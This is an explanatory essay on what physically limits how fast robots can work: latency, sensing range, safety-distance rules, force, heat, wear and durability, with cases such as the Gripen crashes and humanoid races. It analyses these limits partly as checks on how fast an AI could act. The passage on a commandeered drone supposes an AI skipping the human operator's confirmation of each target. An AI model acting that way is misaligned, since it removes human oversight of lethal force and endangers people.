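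The system is less reliable than its perfect flight record suggests. In tests with the drone held still, the program ordered a dodge for only 89% of throws, and for 70% of tennis balls thrown in smoke. Mandaokar and Rinner also replayed 300 recorded throws with the radar's frame rate cut from 100 to 33 frames per second. If every ball is assumed to be heading straight at the drone, the number of throws in which the order came early enough to guarantee a miss fell from 283 to 183. With the balls' measured paths, it fell only from 298 to 288. Small delays therefore still matter when the radar detects an object late.

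### What determines how far a robot can see

A robot's detection range depends on its sensor and the size of the obstacle. The air taxi of Bansal and colleagues uses a laser scanner whose beams are at least one degree apart, and it is guaranteed to detect an object only if two neighbouring beams hit it. For an object 30 centimetres across, this limits the range to at most 8.6 metres. The camera-based aircraft system in *Demonstrating ViSafe* (2025) needs about 14 pixels on another aircraft to track it reliably, so it can track a large drone at 287 metres and a small winged aircraft at 525 metres. At the speeds the study considers, this leaves 14 and 13 seconds respectively before a head-on collision. Saving a tenth of a second of computing would add less than 1% to that time, while doubling the camera's resolution would double it.

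Knowing where everything is helps a robot more than a cleverer program that might recognise an aircraft from fewer pixels, because the robot can then plan far beyond the reach of its sensors. Racing drones exceed 80 kilometres per hour and 4 g (four times the acceleration of gravity), according to the Robotics and Perception Group's *Agile Drone Flight*. A drone braking at 4 g from that speed would need 6.3 metres to stop, so it could not safely fly that fast if it could see only 2 metres ahead, however fast its computer was. On a racecourse, however, it can learn the positions of the gates beforehand. *Monocular Event-Based Vision for Obstacle Avoidance with a Quadrotor* (2024) mentions champion-level performance, but this was on fixed tracks, so it does not show that a drone could fly as fast through an unfamiliar forest.

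A robot playing table tennis cannot know the ball's path in advance. A ball moving at 10 m/s crosses the 2.74-metre table in 0.27 seconds, ignoring air resistance and the bounce. To move its racket 30 centimetres from rest and stop by the time the ball arrives, the robot needs an acceleration of 16 m/s² with no latency, 24 m/s² with 50 milliseconds of latency, and 78 m/s² with 150 milliseconds. If the ball travels twice as fast, even a robot with no latency needs 64 m/s². Reducing latency lowers the required acceleration, but if the arm is too slow even with no latency, it has to be stronger or lighter. The robot could also gain time by predicting the shot from the opponent's swing, before the ball is hit.

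### When the robot has to reason

Recognising that a row of traffic cones marks a forbidden area takes more reasoning than dodging a ball, and current robots can be slow at it. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses a vision-language model, an AI model that interprets images and answers in text, to identify where it is unsafe for a robot to go. The researchers deployed the system on Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics. They assumed a latency of about 3 seconds and a safe starting distance of 4 metres, and set the maximum speed at 0.35 m/s, about a quarter of walking pace.

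The stopping formula alone would allow about 1.3 m/s with that latency and range if the robot could brake at 10 m/s². The speed has to be lower because the model sometimes misses a hazard. At 0.35 m/s, the robot moves about a metre between answers, so the model has three chances to detect a hazard before the robot reaches it. Ravichandran and colleagues assume that the model detects a hazard at least 75% of the time. If its errors were independent, it would miss all three times in at most 1.6% of cases. The real rate is probably higher, because a hazard that is hard to recognise in one picture is often hard to recognise in the next.

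The 3-second figure was also optimistic, since the reasoning module's measured latency averaged 4.37 seconds. With that delay, the robot would complete only two looks in 4 metres, and the chance that both would miss the hazard would be about 6%. In simulation, the system prevented 93% of the unsafe actions, while a filter that only avoided physical obstacles prevented none. Some of the system's failures occurred because correct answers arrived too late.

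Lower latency would help this robot greatly. At 0.3 seconds, it could take three looks while moving at 3.5 m/s, if its legs and brakes could handle that speed. But faster answers may be less accurate. In a test on 100 images, switching to a smaller model cut the latency from 4.1 to 2.2 seconds, but the success rate at identifying unsafe areas fell from 85% to 67%. Stopping the larger model from writing out its reasoning saved 1.3 seconds and lowered its success rate to 77%. A slower model isn't necessarily more accurate, though. One that took 26.6 seconds scored only 73%.

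Faster chips would shorten these delays without losing accuracy, so AI progress could largely remove this limit. Even now, a robot doesn't have to wait for the model before every movement. Spot's controller updated its commands every tenth of a second using the latest map of safe and unsafe areas, while the model prepared the next map. Only the robot's response to hazards that required interpretation had to wait for the model.

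### Robots that inherit their teachers' pace

Many robot arms move slowly because they learn by imitating people who guide an arm remotely, and these operators usually work slowly. The trained program that turns camera images into movements, called a policy, copies their pace along with their technique. This limit has little to do with physics, and engineers have been trying to remove it since about 2025.

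*SAIL* (Ranawaka Arachchige, Chen and colleagues, 2025) ran such policies up to 3.2 times faster than the demonstrations on two kinds of real robot, and up to four times faster in simulation. Playing the movements back faster tends to fail because the arm lags behind its commands and ends up in positions that were not in the policy's training data. SAIL therefore trains the policy on the positions the arm reached during the demonstrations, rather than those the operator commanded, and uses a more precise controller to follow them. It also slows the robot down for delicate steps such as grasping.

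Latency limits the speed-up in a different way from the stopping rule. The policy plans a batch of movements at a time, and the arm carries out one batch while the policy computes the next. If the arm finishes too early, it has nothing left to do. The shortest time per movement is therefore roughly

latency / (movements planned − movements carried over from the previous plan).

Suppose a policy plans 16 movements, carries over 8, and takes 0.2 seconds to turn a picture into a plan. Each movement must then last at least 25 milliseconds. If the demonstrations had one movement every 100 milliseconds, the arm could go at most four times faster than it did in them. Halving the latency would raise this limit to eight times, but the arm would also have to follow commands accurately at that speed, and its motors would have to withstand the extra force and heat.

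Other methods speed up the demonstrations before training. *DemoSpeedup* (2025) measures how much a policy's proposed movements vary from moment to moment, and speeds up a demonstration most where they vary a lot, since precision probably matters less there. The resulting policies work up to three times faster and complete at least as many tasks, and one kept up with a production line that had been too fast for the original policy. *VOLT* (2026) uses AI to divide videos of demonstrations into parts that can be sped up and parts that should stay at their original speed. In its experiments, speeding up everything caused more failures, particularly where the robot had to move precisely.

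Methods from late 2026 are meant to find the right pace more systematically. *EgoSpeedUp* (2026) takes the pace from videos of people using their own hands, while *AdaTempo* (2026) retimes the demonstrations before training so that the robot needs no extra mechanism for choosing its speed. *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026) checks the movements it would make at each available speed against the arm's limits before choosing one.

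These results suggest that AI could make many existing robots about three times faster without new arms, though the highest figures come from selected tasks. The effect on a factory would be smaller. In the earlier example where arm movements took up a fifth of the production cycle, tripling their speed would shorten the cycle by only 13%.

### Keeping clear of people

Where people and robots share a space, safety standards limit speed further. The main international standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, which the International Organization for Standardization revised in 2025. The revision took in a rule called speed and separation monitoring from an earlier technical specification, ISO/TS 15066. The robot has to keep far enough from a person that it can stop before they meet, even if the person keeps walking toward it. For a robot that brakes steadily, the minimum distance is

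S = u(τ + v/a) + vτ + v²/(2a) + C.

Here u is the person's speed. If the system doesn't measure it, the designer has to assume 1.6 m/s, a brisk walk. The first term is the distance the person covers while the robot reacts and brakes, and the next two add up to the robot's stopping distance. C allows for errors in measured positions and for how far a hand or arm could reach into the area before the sensors detect it.

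A robot with a latency of 0.1 seconds, braking of 5 m/s² and an allowance C of 0.3 metres may move at 2.4 m/s when the person is 2 metres away and at 1.0 m/s when they are 1 metre away. At 0.46 metres it must stand still. With no latency, it could move at 2.8 m/s at 2 metres and 1.5 m/s at 1 metre. Reducing latency therefore helps, but a better controller cannot recover the distance used up by the person's approach, which is much of what is available.

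The rule has no purpose in a factory without people. Many factories already avoid it by fencing off their robots and stopping them when someone opens the gate. Inside the fence, a robot can work at full speed as long as it avoids the other machines, whose positions a central controller can track continuously. A fully automated factory could run the whole building this way, with robots also doing the repairs that now bring people inside. It could then run faster, but there would be no people inside who might notice a problem.

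## Limits of force, power and heat

Once people are out of its way, a robot can move as fast as its motors allow. It carries a load from rest to rest in the shortest time the way a drone swerves, by speeding up for half the distance and slowing down for the rest. If a is the highest acceleration, d the distance and t the total time, each half covers d/2 = ½a(t/2)², so

t = 2√(d/a).

If its acceleration and braking are limited to 1 m/s², a load needs at least 2 seconds to move 1 metre from a standing start to a complete stop. Halving that time requires four times the acceleration, which takes four times the force and eight times the peak power.

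### What a faster move costs

To make the same move k times faster, the motor must give the load k² times the acceleration, which takes k² times the force. The load's top speed, which it reaches halfway, rises by a factor of k. Power is force times speed, so peak power rises by a factor of k³.

Heating increases even faster. An electric motor's torque (turning force) is roughly proportional to the current through its windings, and the windings heat up in proportion to the square of the current. In a direct-drive motor, which turns the joint without gears, producing k² times the force takes k² times the current and heats the windings k⁴ times as fast.

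The table applies this to a 5-kilogram load that travels 1 metre. It ignores friction and gravity, and assumes that the windings give off half a watt of heat at the original pace.

| Speed-up | Time | Force | Peak power | Winding heat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 s | 5 N | 5 W | 0.5 W |
| 2 | 1 s | 20 N | 40 W | 8 W |
| 10 | 0.2 s | 500 N | 5 kW | 5 kW |
| 100 | 0.02 s | 50,000 N | 5 MW | 50 MW |

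Making a movement ten times faster takes 100 times the force, 1,000 times the peak power and 10,000 times the cooling. Making it a hundred times faster would melt any motor of a similar size.

Better planning saves little of this heat. Full thrust followed by full braking is the fastest way to make a move with limited force. The move that produces the least heat in a given time starts with a harder push, eases off steadily toward the middle and then brakes increasingly hard. It produces 25% less heat than full thrust and full braking, which lets an arm limited by heat work about 7% faster, but it needs 1.5 times the peak force.

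### The hundredfold drone

The forum commenter who doubted that an AI could make a commandeered drone move a hundred times faster said it would take at least 10,000 times the energy. That is correct for kinetic energy, which grows with the square of speed. The energy needed to overcome air resistance for each metre flown increases by the same factor, at least below the speed of sound.

For an electric motor that starts and stops, the figure is too low. At the original pace, the 5-kilogram load needs 2.5 joules of motion energy, and the windings lose another joule as heat. At a hundred times the pace, the load needs 25,000 joules and the windings lose a million. If braking recovers nothing, the total energy per move rises by a factor of about 290,000. Recovering all the motion energy would hardly help, because nearly all the loss is heat in the windings. The motor could also make a hundred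 times as many moves per second, which would raise its average power consumption by a factor of about 29 million.

The energy argument rules out a machine that moves a hundred times faster, but a drone could still complete an attack much sooner without moving faster. In the commenter's example, a military drone has to wait for a human operator to confirm each target. If the wait takes 60 seconds and aiming takes 2, an AI that skips the confirmation acts 31 times as fast without using more force. The commenter accepted that an AI might become a hundred times more effective through better choices while its drones flew at normal speed.

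### What the load can bear

A robot with strong enough motors can still drop or break what it carries. For example, a gripper might hold a 1-kilogram glass jar between two rubber pads, each pressing with 30 newtons. With a friction coefficient of 0.5, the pads can hold the jar against a total force of 30 newtons. Gravity pulls down with 9.8 newtons, which leaves about 28 newtons for sideways acceleration because the two forces are at right angles. The jar therefore needs at least 0.38 seconds to travel 1 metre from rest to rest without slipping.

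Moving the jar ten times faster would require squeezing it with a force of about 2,800 newtons, roughly the weight of a 290-kilogram object. If the jar cracks at 200 newtons, the move takes at least 0.14 seconds, whatever motor is used. A holder that pushed the jar from behind would not depend on friction, so changing the holder would help more here than improving the controller.

Liquids in open containers lower the limit on acceleration because they can spill. When an open glass of water accelerates at 5 m/s², the water's surface settles at a tilt of 27 degrees. In a glass 7 centimetres wide, that raises the water at the rear edge by 1.8 centimetres, and a sudden start makes it slosh higher. A robot can prevent spills by tilting the glass into the acceleration or putting a lid on it. Brittle parts are harder to protect because their own inertia strains them. Making the same move in half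 the time quadruples the stress, which uses up a circuit board's fourfold safety margin. Solid steel parts tolerate far more stress, so these limits slow some industries much more than others.

### Stable only near the target

With a stable machine, running out of force costs time, as it did for the car that lost speed on a hill. With an unstable one, it can cost the machine. Suppose such a plant has strayed a distance x from its target. It drifts away at a speed px, while the actuator can push it back at a speed of at most U. Beyond

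x = U/p

the drift is faster than the strongest correction, and no controller can bring the plant back. Because the error also grows during the latency τ, the farthest recoverable error at the outset is only (U/p)e^(−pτ).

A hand that can accelerate at 5 m/s² and reacts without delay can keep a balanced stick from falling if it leans no more than about 29 degrees. For a person with a delay of 0.3 seconds, the limit is 11 degrees for a 1-metre stick and 1.5 degrees for a 10-centimetre stick. For a machine with a delay of 0.02 seconds, the limits are 27 and 24 degrees. Faster reactions help more with the short stick, but only a stronger push would raise the 29-degree limit.

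Stein pointed out that a limit on how quickly an actuator can move has the same effect as a limit on its force. He simulated a controller for the X-29, the unstable research aircraft that barely had enough bandwidth, and capped how fast its control surfaces could turn. After small commands, the aircraft overshot by about 100% and then settled. Once commands were large enough to drive the surfaces to their maximum rate, a very small further increase in the command made the aircraft diverge.

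The reason is that a saturated actuator adds delay. Klyde and Mitchell, in *Investigating the Role of Rate Limiting in Pilot-Induced Oscillations*, simulated an actuator that normally lagged 0.05 seconds behind its commands. When the commands swung back and forth too fast for it to follow, the lag grew to 0.15 seconds. For a heavily saturated actuator that otherwise responds instantly, the added lag φ follows from

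cos φ = πV/(2Aω),

where V is the actuator's maximum speed and A and ω are the size and frequency of the commanded swing. According to Rundqwist and Ståhl-Gunnarsson (1996), in *Phase compensation of rate limiters in unstable aircraft*, modern unstable fighters typically have a phase margin of 45 degrees. By this formula, commands that call for 2.2 times the surfaces' maximum speed add 45 degrees of lag. At the frequency where the loop has the least lag to spare, that uses up the entire margin.

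A pilot who sees the aircraft respond late tends to move the stick farther and faster, which lengthens the delay. Engineers call the resulting swings a pilot-induced oscillation. One occurred in 1959 when the X-15 rocket plane came in to land after its first flight. Its tail surfaces could turn at 15 degrees per second, and the oscillation had a frequency of 3.3 radians per second. The formula gives an added delay of 0.2 seconds for swings of 9 degrees and 0.33 seconds for swings of 15 degrees. The usual linear tests, which leave out saturation, had rated the aircraft safe from such oscillations.

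Saturation did not harm the handling of a naturally stable aircraft. In 1997, students at the US Air Force's test pilot school flew a jet that could imitate other aircraft, including a design that handled crisply without feedback. The pilot rated this design better with its elevator limited to 20 degrees per second than with no limit, because the limit softened its abrupt response.

### The Gripen crashes

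A prototype of Saab's Gripen fighter, about half as unstable as the X-29, crashed while landing in 1989. Stein, relying on media reports, attributed the crash to control laws that became unstable when the control surfaces were moving as fast as they could.

The official finding supports part of this account. Aerogrammet's *Okontrollerbar tippsvängning orsakade JAS-haveriet* (March 1989), an article in the staff newsletter of a company in the group that built the Gripen, reports that Sweden's accident investigation board, Statens haverikommission, found that the aircraft had entered a growing pitch oscillation. The pilot had moved the stick more than the designers had assumed, which used up the stability margin. The manufacturers' inquiry added that the control program had delayed the pilot's commands until he fell out of step with the aircraft. The newsletter does not mention the control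 surfaces' maximum rate, although Klyde and Mitchell later listed this crash among those that involved that limit.

The evidence for a second crash is much clearer. On 8 August 1993 the same pilot was flying a Gripen in a display over central Stockholm. According to Statens haverikommission's *Rapport ML 1993:3* (1993), when he rolled out of a slow turn, the aircraft rolled farther than he expected. He corrected, and the control surfaces began to move at their maximum rate. The delay between stick and response grew, and the aircraft began to swing in both roll and pitch. About 2.5 seconds after he began the roll-out, it was beyond control. He pushed the stick fully forward, but the surfaces could not deflect far enough to stop the nose from rising. He ejected safely.

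The aircraft had a warning light for this condition, but it came on after control was already lost, because the designers had delayed all such warnings by about a second to prevent false alarms. A test engineer had already lost control in the simulator after a few full movements of the stick, and a test pilot had repeated this with more difficulty. Reviewers took no action because they did not expect anyone to fly that way.

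The board blamed faults in the control system for both crashes. A parliamentary commission said the two faults were different, according to *Positivt innehåll* (1994), a summary of its report in the air force magazine FV-nytt. Saab had therefore repaired the first without finding the second. Stein had warned in 1989 that a redesign could bring only limited improvement, because a controller that demands less of the control surfaces also corrects errors less well.

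An AI pilot could have tracked how much further the control surfaces could move and avoided commands that would use up the remaining movement. That would probably have prevented the 1993 crash, but the board noted that any function that keeps an aircraft away from its limit also reduces its performance.

### What limits robots now

Most robots reach their heat limit before their force limit. A motor's peak torque is what it can produce briefly, and its continuous torque is what it can sustain without overheating. Because heat grows with the square of torque, a motor whose peak torque is four times its continuous torque can run at its peak for at most a sixteenth of the time, even if it produces no torque the rest of the time.

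Long-distance running tests this limit well because the motors run without a break. At Beijing's humanoid half-marathon in April 2026, a robot called Lightning, built by the Chinese smartphone maker Honor, covered the 21 kilometres in 50 minutes and 26 seconds. Yicai Global's *Honor's Robot Smashes Human Record at World's Second Half-Marathon for Androids* (2026) compares this with the human record of 57:20 and the previous year's winning robot time of 2:40:42. Lightning averaged 7.0 metres per second, against 2.2 for the 2025 winner. Only six of the 21 robots finished the 2025 race, according to The Next Web's *A humanoid robot just beat the human half-marathon world record* (2026).

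If the 2025 winner had taken the same steps 3.2 times as fast, its motors would have had to shed about 100 times as much heat. Honor built a different robot, Lightning, with legs about 95 centimetres long, Honor engineer Du Xiaodi told PBS (2026). Longer legs can cover the same ground with fewer swings. The motors produce up to 400 newton-metres of torque, and a pump circulates more than four litres of coolant a minute. If the coolant is water and warms by 10 °C, it carries away about 2.8 kilowatts of heat. Caixin Global (2026) reports that the robot's two batteries can be swapped without switching it off, and that the team ran 40,000 tests over 3,000 kilometres.

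The race shows that one year of redesign can more than triple a robot's sustained pace, but not how much of the gain came from cooling rather than from longer legs, stronger motors or better control. Running on a road is also simpler than most work, since the robot repeats one motion and carries only itself. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress in *Humanoid robot beats human half marathon record in China race* that such machines remain far from real-world use, though Du expected the cooling system and the sturdier structure to be useful in industry.

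Heat and power are easier to manage in factory arms than in humanoids. Friedrich (2026), in *AI can't outrun a humanoid's hardware*, points out that an arm bolted to the floor can draw power through thick cables and keep its motor electronics in a cabinet. A humanoid has to carry all of this, and it has 30 or more joints, compared with six or seven in an arm. Friedrich, an executive at a chip company that supplies the robotics industry, recommends a higher voltage. Going from 12 to 48 volts delivers the same power with a quarter of the current, which cuts the heat lost in the wiring to a sixteenth. But the heat in the motor windings depends on torque, so a higher supply voltage alone doesn't reduce it.

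Weight adds to the load on every joint below it. RoboticsTomorrow's *The Mass Penalty Spiral*, an opinion piece by an actuator manufacturer, describes how a stronger elbow motor needs a heavier gearbox, and the extra weight then requires a bigger motor at the hip. The piece gives no figures, but the spiral usually ends. If every added kilogram requires another r kilograms of motor and structure to carry it, each initial kilogram adds 1/(1 − r) kilograms in total, which is 2 kilograms when r is 0.5 and 5 kilograms when r is 0.8. If r reaches 1, the added weight grows without limit and a bigger motor cannot help.

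### What redesign can change

Engineers can relax each of these limits, but because the requirements grow as powers of k, speed increases by a smaller factor than the limit does. Each row of the table assumes that no other limit constrains the machine.

| Change | How much faster one move becomes |
|---|---|
| Ten times the force | 3.2 times |
| Ten times the peak power | 2.2 times |
| Ten times the cooling | 1.8 times |
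| Half the moving mass, same motor force | 1.4 times |
| A quarter of the distance | 2 times |

Lighter robot arms move faster because a motor often uses most of its force to move the arm itself. If the arm's moving parts weigh 45 kilograms and the load weighs 5, halving the weight of the moving parts makes each move 35% faster, while removing the load would make it only 5% faster. Delta robots, which pick food off conveyor belts, take this furthest by fixing the motors to the frame so that they swing only thin rods.

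Shortening the distance is the easiest way to save time. Moving a parts bin from 1 metre away to 25 centimetres away halves the time of each trip, with the same motor and no extra heat. An AI that planned a whole factory could find many such savings, and smaller machines save time in the same way because their parts travel shorter distances.

Adding machines raises output with far less heat than speeding them up. Ten of the slow arms from the first table together move five loads a second and produce 5 watts of winding heat. One arm working ten times as fast also moves five loads a second, but produces 5,000 watts. The ten arms take up more space and need ten sets of parts, and each load still spends 2 seconds in motion. A factory can accept that because it can work on many items at once. A robot that has to catch a falling object cannot divide the job among ten slow arms, so it needs a fast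 arm and has to handle the extra heat.

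## Wear: what running machines harder costs

Ten slow arms also outlast one fast arm, because most kinds of wear increase faster than speed does. Cooling can keep a motor from overheating, but it doesn't stop a bearing from flaking or a gear tooth from cracking. An AI can ignore this wear if it needs a machine for a single afternoon, but if it wants to expand for years, it has to replace everything it wears out.

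### How parts wear out

When two surfaces slide over each other, their microscopic high points touch, stick and break off. Engineers have estimated the loss since the 1950s with Archard's law,

W = K F s / H,

where W is the volume of material lost, F the force pressing the surfaces together, s the distance they slide and H the hardness of the softer surface. K is a coefficient that engineers measure by experiment. If the force stays the same, a machine running twice as fast loses twice as much material per hour and no more per item it makes. If the force comes from the machine's own inertia, it grows with the square of speed, and doubling the speed multiplies the hourly loss by eight.

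The law is only approximate, because K has to cover everything the other terms leave out. *Archard's Law* (2025), a review from Northwestern University, describes magnesium composites that wear more slowly at higher sliding speeds because a protective oxide layer forms on them. It also cites a model fitted to wear data from composites, in which the wear rate rose with pressure to the power 0.257 and speed to the power 1.503. Under that model, doubling the speed with inertial loads would multiply wear by about four instead of eight.

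Ball bearings avoid most sliding, but every passing ball squeezes the steel track beneath it. After millions of passes, small flakes of steel break away, a process called rolling fatigue. NSK's *Dynamic Load Ratings and Fatigue Life* gives the standard rule for a ball bearing's life, in millions of revolutions:

L = (C/F)³.

Schaeffler's *Load carrying capacity and life* defines L as the life that 90% of identical bearings reach before showing the first signs of fatigue. C is the bearing's load rating, the load at which L is one million revolutions.

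A bearing that carries a tenth of its rated load should last a billion revolutions, or 1.9 years of continuous running at 1,000 revolutions per minute. Doubling the load cuts this to 12 weeks. If the load is inertial, doubling the speed instead quadruples the load and uses up the revolutions twice as fast, so the bearing lasts five and a half days.

A bearing's actual life at high speed may be even shorter than calculated. The international standard behind these calculations does not cover wear, corrosion or electrical erosion (ISO, 2007), and the bearing maker SKF considers the calculations valid only at normal speeds. Bearing steel also loses hardness at high temperatures, according to NSK.

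Repeated loading also cracks parts that neither slide nor roll, such as frames, shafts and welds. This process, called metal fatigue, breaks a part under a load it could easily bear once. For welded steel, engineers commonly assume that the number of load cycles to failure falls with the cube of the stress, the same exponent as for ball bearings. Smooth steel parts in clean, dry conditions have a fatigue limit, a stress below which they last almost indefinitely and above which their life falls steeply. If the stress from inertia in such a part is a quarter of that limit, the machine can run at double speed with almost no fatigue damage.

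### Cutting tools

For the tools that cut metal, the American engineer Frederick Taylor found a similar law early in the twentieth century. If v is the cutting speed and t the life of the tool,

v tⁿ = constant.

Digges's *Cutting Tests with Cemented Tungsten Carbide Lathe Tools* reports tests at the US Bureau of Standards in 1930, in which n was about one-fifth for carbide tools cutting nickel steel without coolant. Tool life therefore falls with roughly the fifth power of speed. The table converts his measurements to metres and adds the average speed a lathe would achieve if each tool change took five minutes.

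| Cutting speed (m/min) | Tool life (min) | Length cut per tool (m) | Average speed with tool changes (m/min) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 155.9 | 4,280 | 26.6 |
| 37 | 45.9 | 1,680 | 33.0 |
| 43 | 21.2 | 905 | 34.5 |
| 49 | 9.0 | 439 | 31.4 |

Raising the cutting speed from 43 to 49 metres per minute lowers output, because the lathe is then stopped for tool changes more than a third of the time. When n is one-fifth, output is highest if a tool lasts four times as long as it takes to change. A robot that halved the changing time could run the lathe 15% faster and produce 15% more, but it would use twice as many tools per hour.

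Industrial Press' *Machinery's Handbook* (2020) shows that tool life peaks at some speed and gets shorter below it, so running slower doesn't always make a tool last longer. Taylor's law also overestimates tool life when tools last less than about five minutes.

Doubling the speed shortens each part's life, in running hours, by the following factors. Every row except the one for cutting tools assumes inertial loads.

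| Part | Law | Life at double speed |
|---|---|---|
| Sliding surface | Archard | 1/8 |
| Carbide cutting tool | Taylor, n = 1/5 | 1/32 |
| Ball bearing | Inverse cube of load | 1/128 |
| Welded steel above any fatigue limit | Inverse cube of stress | 1/128 |

### How much overspeed pays

An AI that wants its stock of machines to grow quickly has to weigh faster production against faster wear. For example, suppose a machine lasts as long as its ball bearings, and their loads come entirely from inertia. At k times normal speed, the loads rise by a factor of k², so the bearings last only 1/k⁶ as many revolutions. They also turn k times as fast, so their life in hours falls by a factor of k⁷.

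Let P be the machine's payback time at normal speed, the time it needs to produce as much as it took to build it, and T its normal life. Production then adds to the stock at a rate of k/P and wear removes k⁷/T, so the net growth rate is

k/P − k⁷/T.

This is highest when a small increase in speed adds as much production as wear, which happens when 1/P equals 7k⁶/T. The best speed is therefore

k = (T/7P)^(1/6).

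The table shows the result for a machine that normally lasts 20 years.

| | P = 1 year | P = 0.1 years |
|---|---|---|
| Best speed-up | 19% | 75% |
| Machine life at that speed | 5.9 years | 4.8 months |
| Growth rate at normal speed | 0.95 per year | 9.95 per year |
| Growth rate at the best speed | 1.02 per year | 15.0 per year |
| Speed at which growth stops | 1.65 times normal | 2.4 times normal |

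Overspeed raises growth by only about 7% when the payback time is a year, but by half when it is five weeks. In both cases, each machine produces enough to build seven others before it wears out, so a seventh of all output goes to replacing worn machines. Better materials do not raise the best speed much, because it rises with the sixth root of a machine's normal lifetime, so a machine that normally lasts ten times as long should run only 47% faster.

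The formula treats failures as random, with new machines as likely to break as old ones. If every machine instead ran perfectly until the end of its life, few machines in a fast-growing stock would be old enough to fail. The best speed-up would then be about 35% with the longer payback time and nearly 100% with the shorter one. Bearings are closer to the random case. Their median life is no more than about five times the life that 90% of them reach, according to NHBB's *Engineering Reference*. If failures were purely random, the ratio would be 6.6.

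A more serious weakness of the example is its assumption that the whole machine is discarded when a bearing fails. Suppose a robot could replace the worn bearings quickly for 1% of the machine's cost. With a payback time of one year, the best speed would rise to 2.6 times normal. A direct-drive motor would then produce about 43 times as much heat in its windings, so overheating would probably limit the machine before wear did. Designers can also fit stronger bearings at the start. Doubling the load rating makes a bearing last eight times as long. Where the load comes from gravity, as on many conveyors, it doesn't change with speed, so running k times faster shortens bearing life only by a factor of k.

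Overspeed is therefore most useful in emergencies and least useful for long-term growth. An AI could run a factory at double speed for a few days and accept the damage. If it kept this up in the example with the one-year payback time, machines would wear out more than three times as fast as they were replaced.

### What robots in factories show

Conventional robot arms can work for years. *Geometric Attractor Monitoring* (Bonsergent-Brachet, Read and Abboud, 2026), which has a co-author at the carmaker Renault, studied 21 robots from a car-making fleet of about 5,000. Over a period of up to three years, 16 had no documented mechanical problems and five broke down. The researchers chose these robots to test a method of detecting wear, so their failure rate is a poor guide to the whole fleet's.

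One method measures how far the torque at each joint differs from what the controller expects. It learns the range of patterns that occur while a robot is healthy and raises a warning score when new patterns appear. This helps maintenance workers find a faulty joint before it breaks. An AI could use such warnings to run each machine close to the end of its life without a sudden stoppage, though worn joints would still need replacing.

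There is less data on humanoid robots, and most of it comes from their makers. *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production*, BMW's own account by Torka, reports that a robot called Figure 02 helped produce more than 30,000 cars at the company's South Carolina plant over ten months in 2025 by placing sheet-metal parts for welding. BMW considers the trial a success but gives no failure rate.

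*F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*, by the robot's maker, Figure, reports more than 1,250 hours of running time with "minimal hardware failures". The forearm failed most often, because it had to allow movement in three directions and hold electronics that gave off heat, all in a small space. For the next model, Figure removed a circuit board and the moving cables from the wrist. The 1,250 hours amount to only 52 days of continuous work, too little to show how the robot would wear over several years. Figure's claims also deserve some caution. In February 2025, its chief executive described a fleet already at work in the plant, but a BMW spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that until some time in March a single robot had only practised there outside production hours.

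In May 2026, three of the newer Figure 03 robots sorted packages for 200 hours without a hardware failure, according to heise online's *Figure AI demonstrates robot in 200-hour work deployment*. Even if all three worked the whole time, robots that break down every few hundred hours would be fairly likely to complete those 600 hours without a failure. At the usual 95% confidence level, the test rules out only an average of less than about 200 hours between failures. Agility Robotics' humanoid Digit has run for longer in a real warehouse, moving more than 100,000 containers according to the company's *Digit Moves Over 100,000 Totes in Commercial Deployment*, but that count doesn't show how often it needed repair.

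Humanoids tend to fail more often than simpler robots because they have so many joints. If each joint fails at random once in 20,000 hours on average, an arm with six joints fails about every 3,300 hours. A humanoid with 30 joints fails about every 670 hours, or once every four weeks of continuous work, unless it can keep working with a broken joint.

Tesla is trying to solve this problem for its humanoid, Optimus. *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026) reports that by September 2026 Tesla was building several hundred a week, but the hands broke and suppliers could not keep up. In October, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said the company still had to make sure the robot doesn't wear out after a month of use. *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) reports that a Tesla engineer doubted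 the reliability of custom gears. Musk said the fingers have to be soft enough to handle delicate objects yet survive constant wear, and unlike human skin they cannot heal. He expected to solve these problems around the end of 2027.

Even a large factory could keep far fewer robots in service if they wore out quickly. Tesla is designing its line to build about 20,000 robots a week. At that rate, the number in working order would level off at about 87,000 if each robot lasted a month, and at 5.2 million if each lasted five years.

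Makers are quickly learning to find weak parts. Figure raised production of its newest robot from one a day to one an hour in less than 120 days, and more than 80% of the robots pass their final inspection the first time. Before delivery, the robots squat, jog and lift their arms thousands of times so that faulty parts fail in the factory. Figure also uses failures in the field to redesign parts. AI could speed up this analysis and redesign, but a new gear still has to run for a long time, or under a heavier load than normal, to show how long it lasts.

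### Machines built to be replaced

The best counterargument is that a fast-growing system doesn't need durable machines. Damon Binder, a physicist at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving who studies how fast an AI-run economy could grow, argued in an interview with the research organisation Forethought that such an economy would use cheap, disposable infrastructure. He has designed solar equipment to last one year instead of the usual twenty-five. Most of the mass of today's panels is there so that they can survive decades outdoors. Binder's panel is a plastic film that weighs about 100 grams per square metre, which robots would unroll on the ground and fasten with steel staples. He estimates that the complete system, including batteries and a 1,000-kilometre power line, would take about ten days to generate the energy used to make it.

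A one-year life is enough because most of the equipment in a fast-growing stock is new. The table compares machines that last one year with machines that last 25. The middle column shows what share of the stock would be more than a year old if nothing wore out. The last column shows the most a 25-year machine could cost to build without slowing growth, as a multiple of the cost of a one-year machine.

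| Doubling time of the stock | Share older than one year | Highest worthwhile cost of a 25-year machine |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 93% | 12 times |
| 1 year | 50% | 2 times |
| 3 months | 6% | 1.07 times |
| 1 month | 0.02% | 1.0002 times |

At today's slow growth rates, paying for durability makes sense. But if the stock of machines doubles every three months, a machine that lasts 25 times as long as another is worth only 7% more. Wear would then slow expansion very little, as long as designers could make short-lived machines much more cheaply. This argument is partly circular, because disposable machines suit an economy that already doubles within months. An economy that starts out slower would need its machines to last until growth picked up.

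Binder's short-lived batteries still need a catalyst that survives a year of daily use, but researchers have so far demonstrated it for only hundreds of hours. He calls this the biggest open assumption in the design. Simpler catalysts are a fallback, and would reduce the share of stored energy the batteries return only slightly, from about 55% to 50%.

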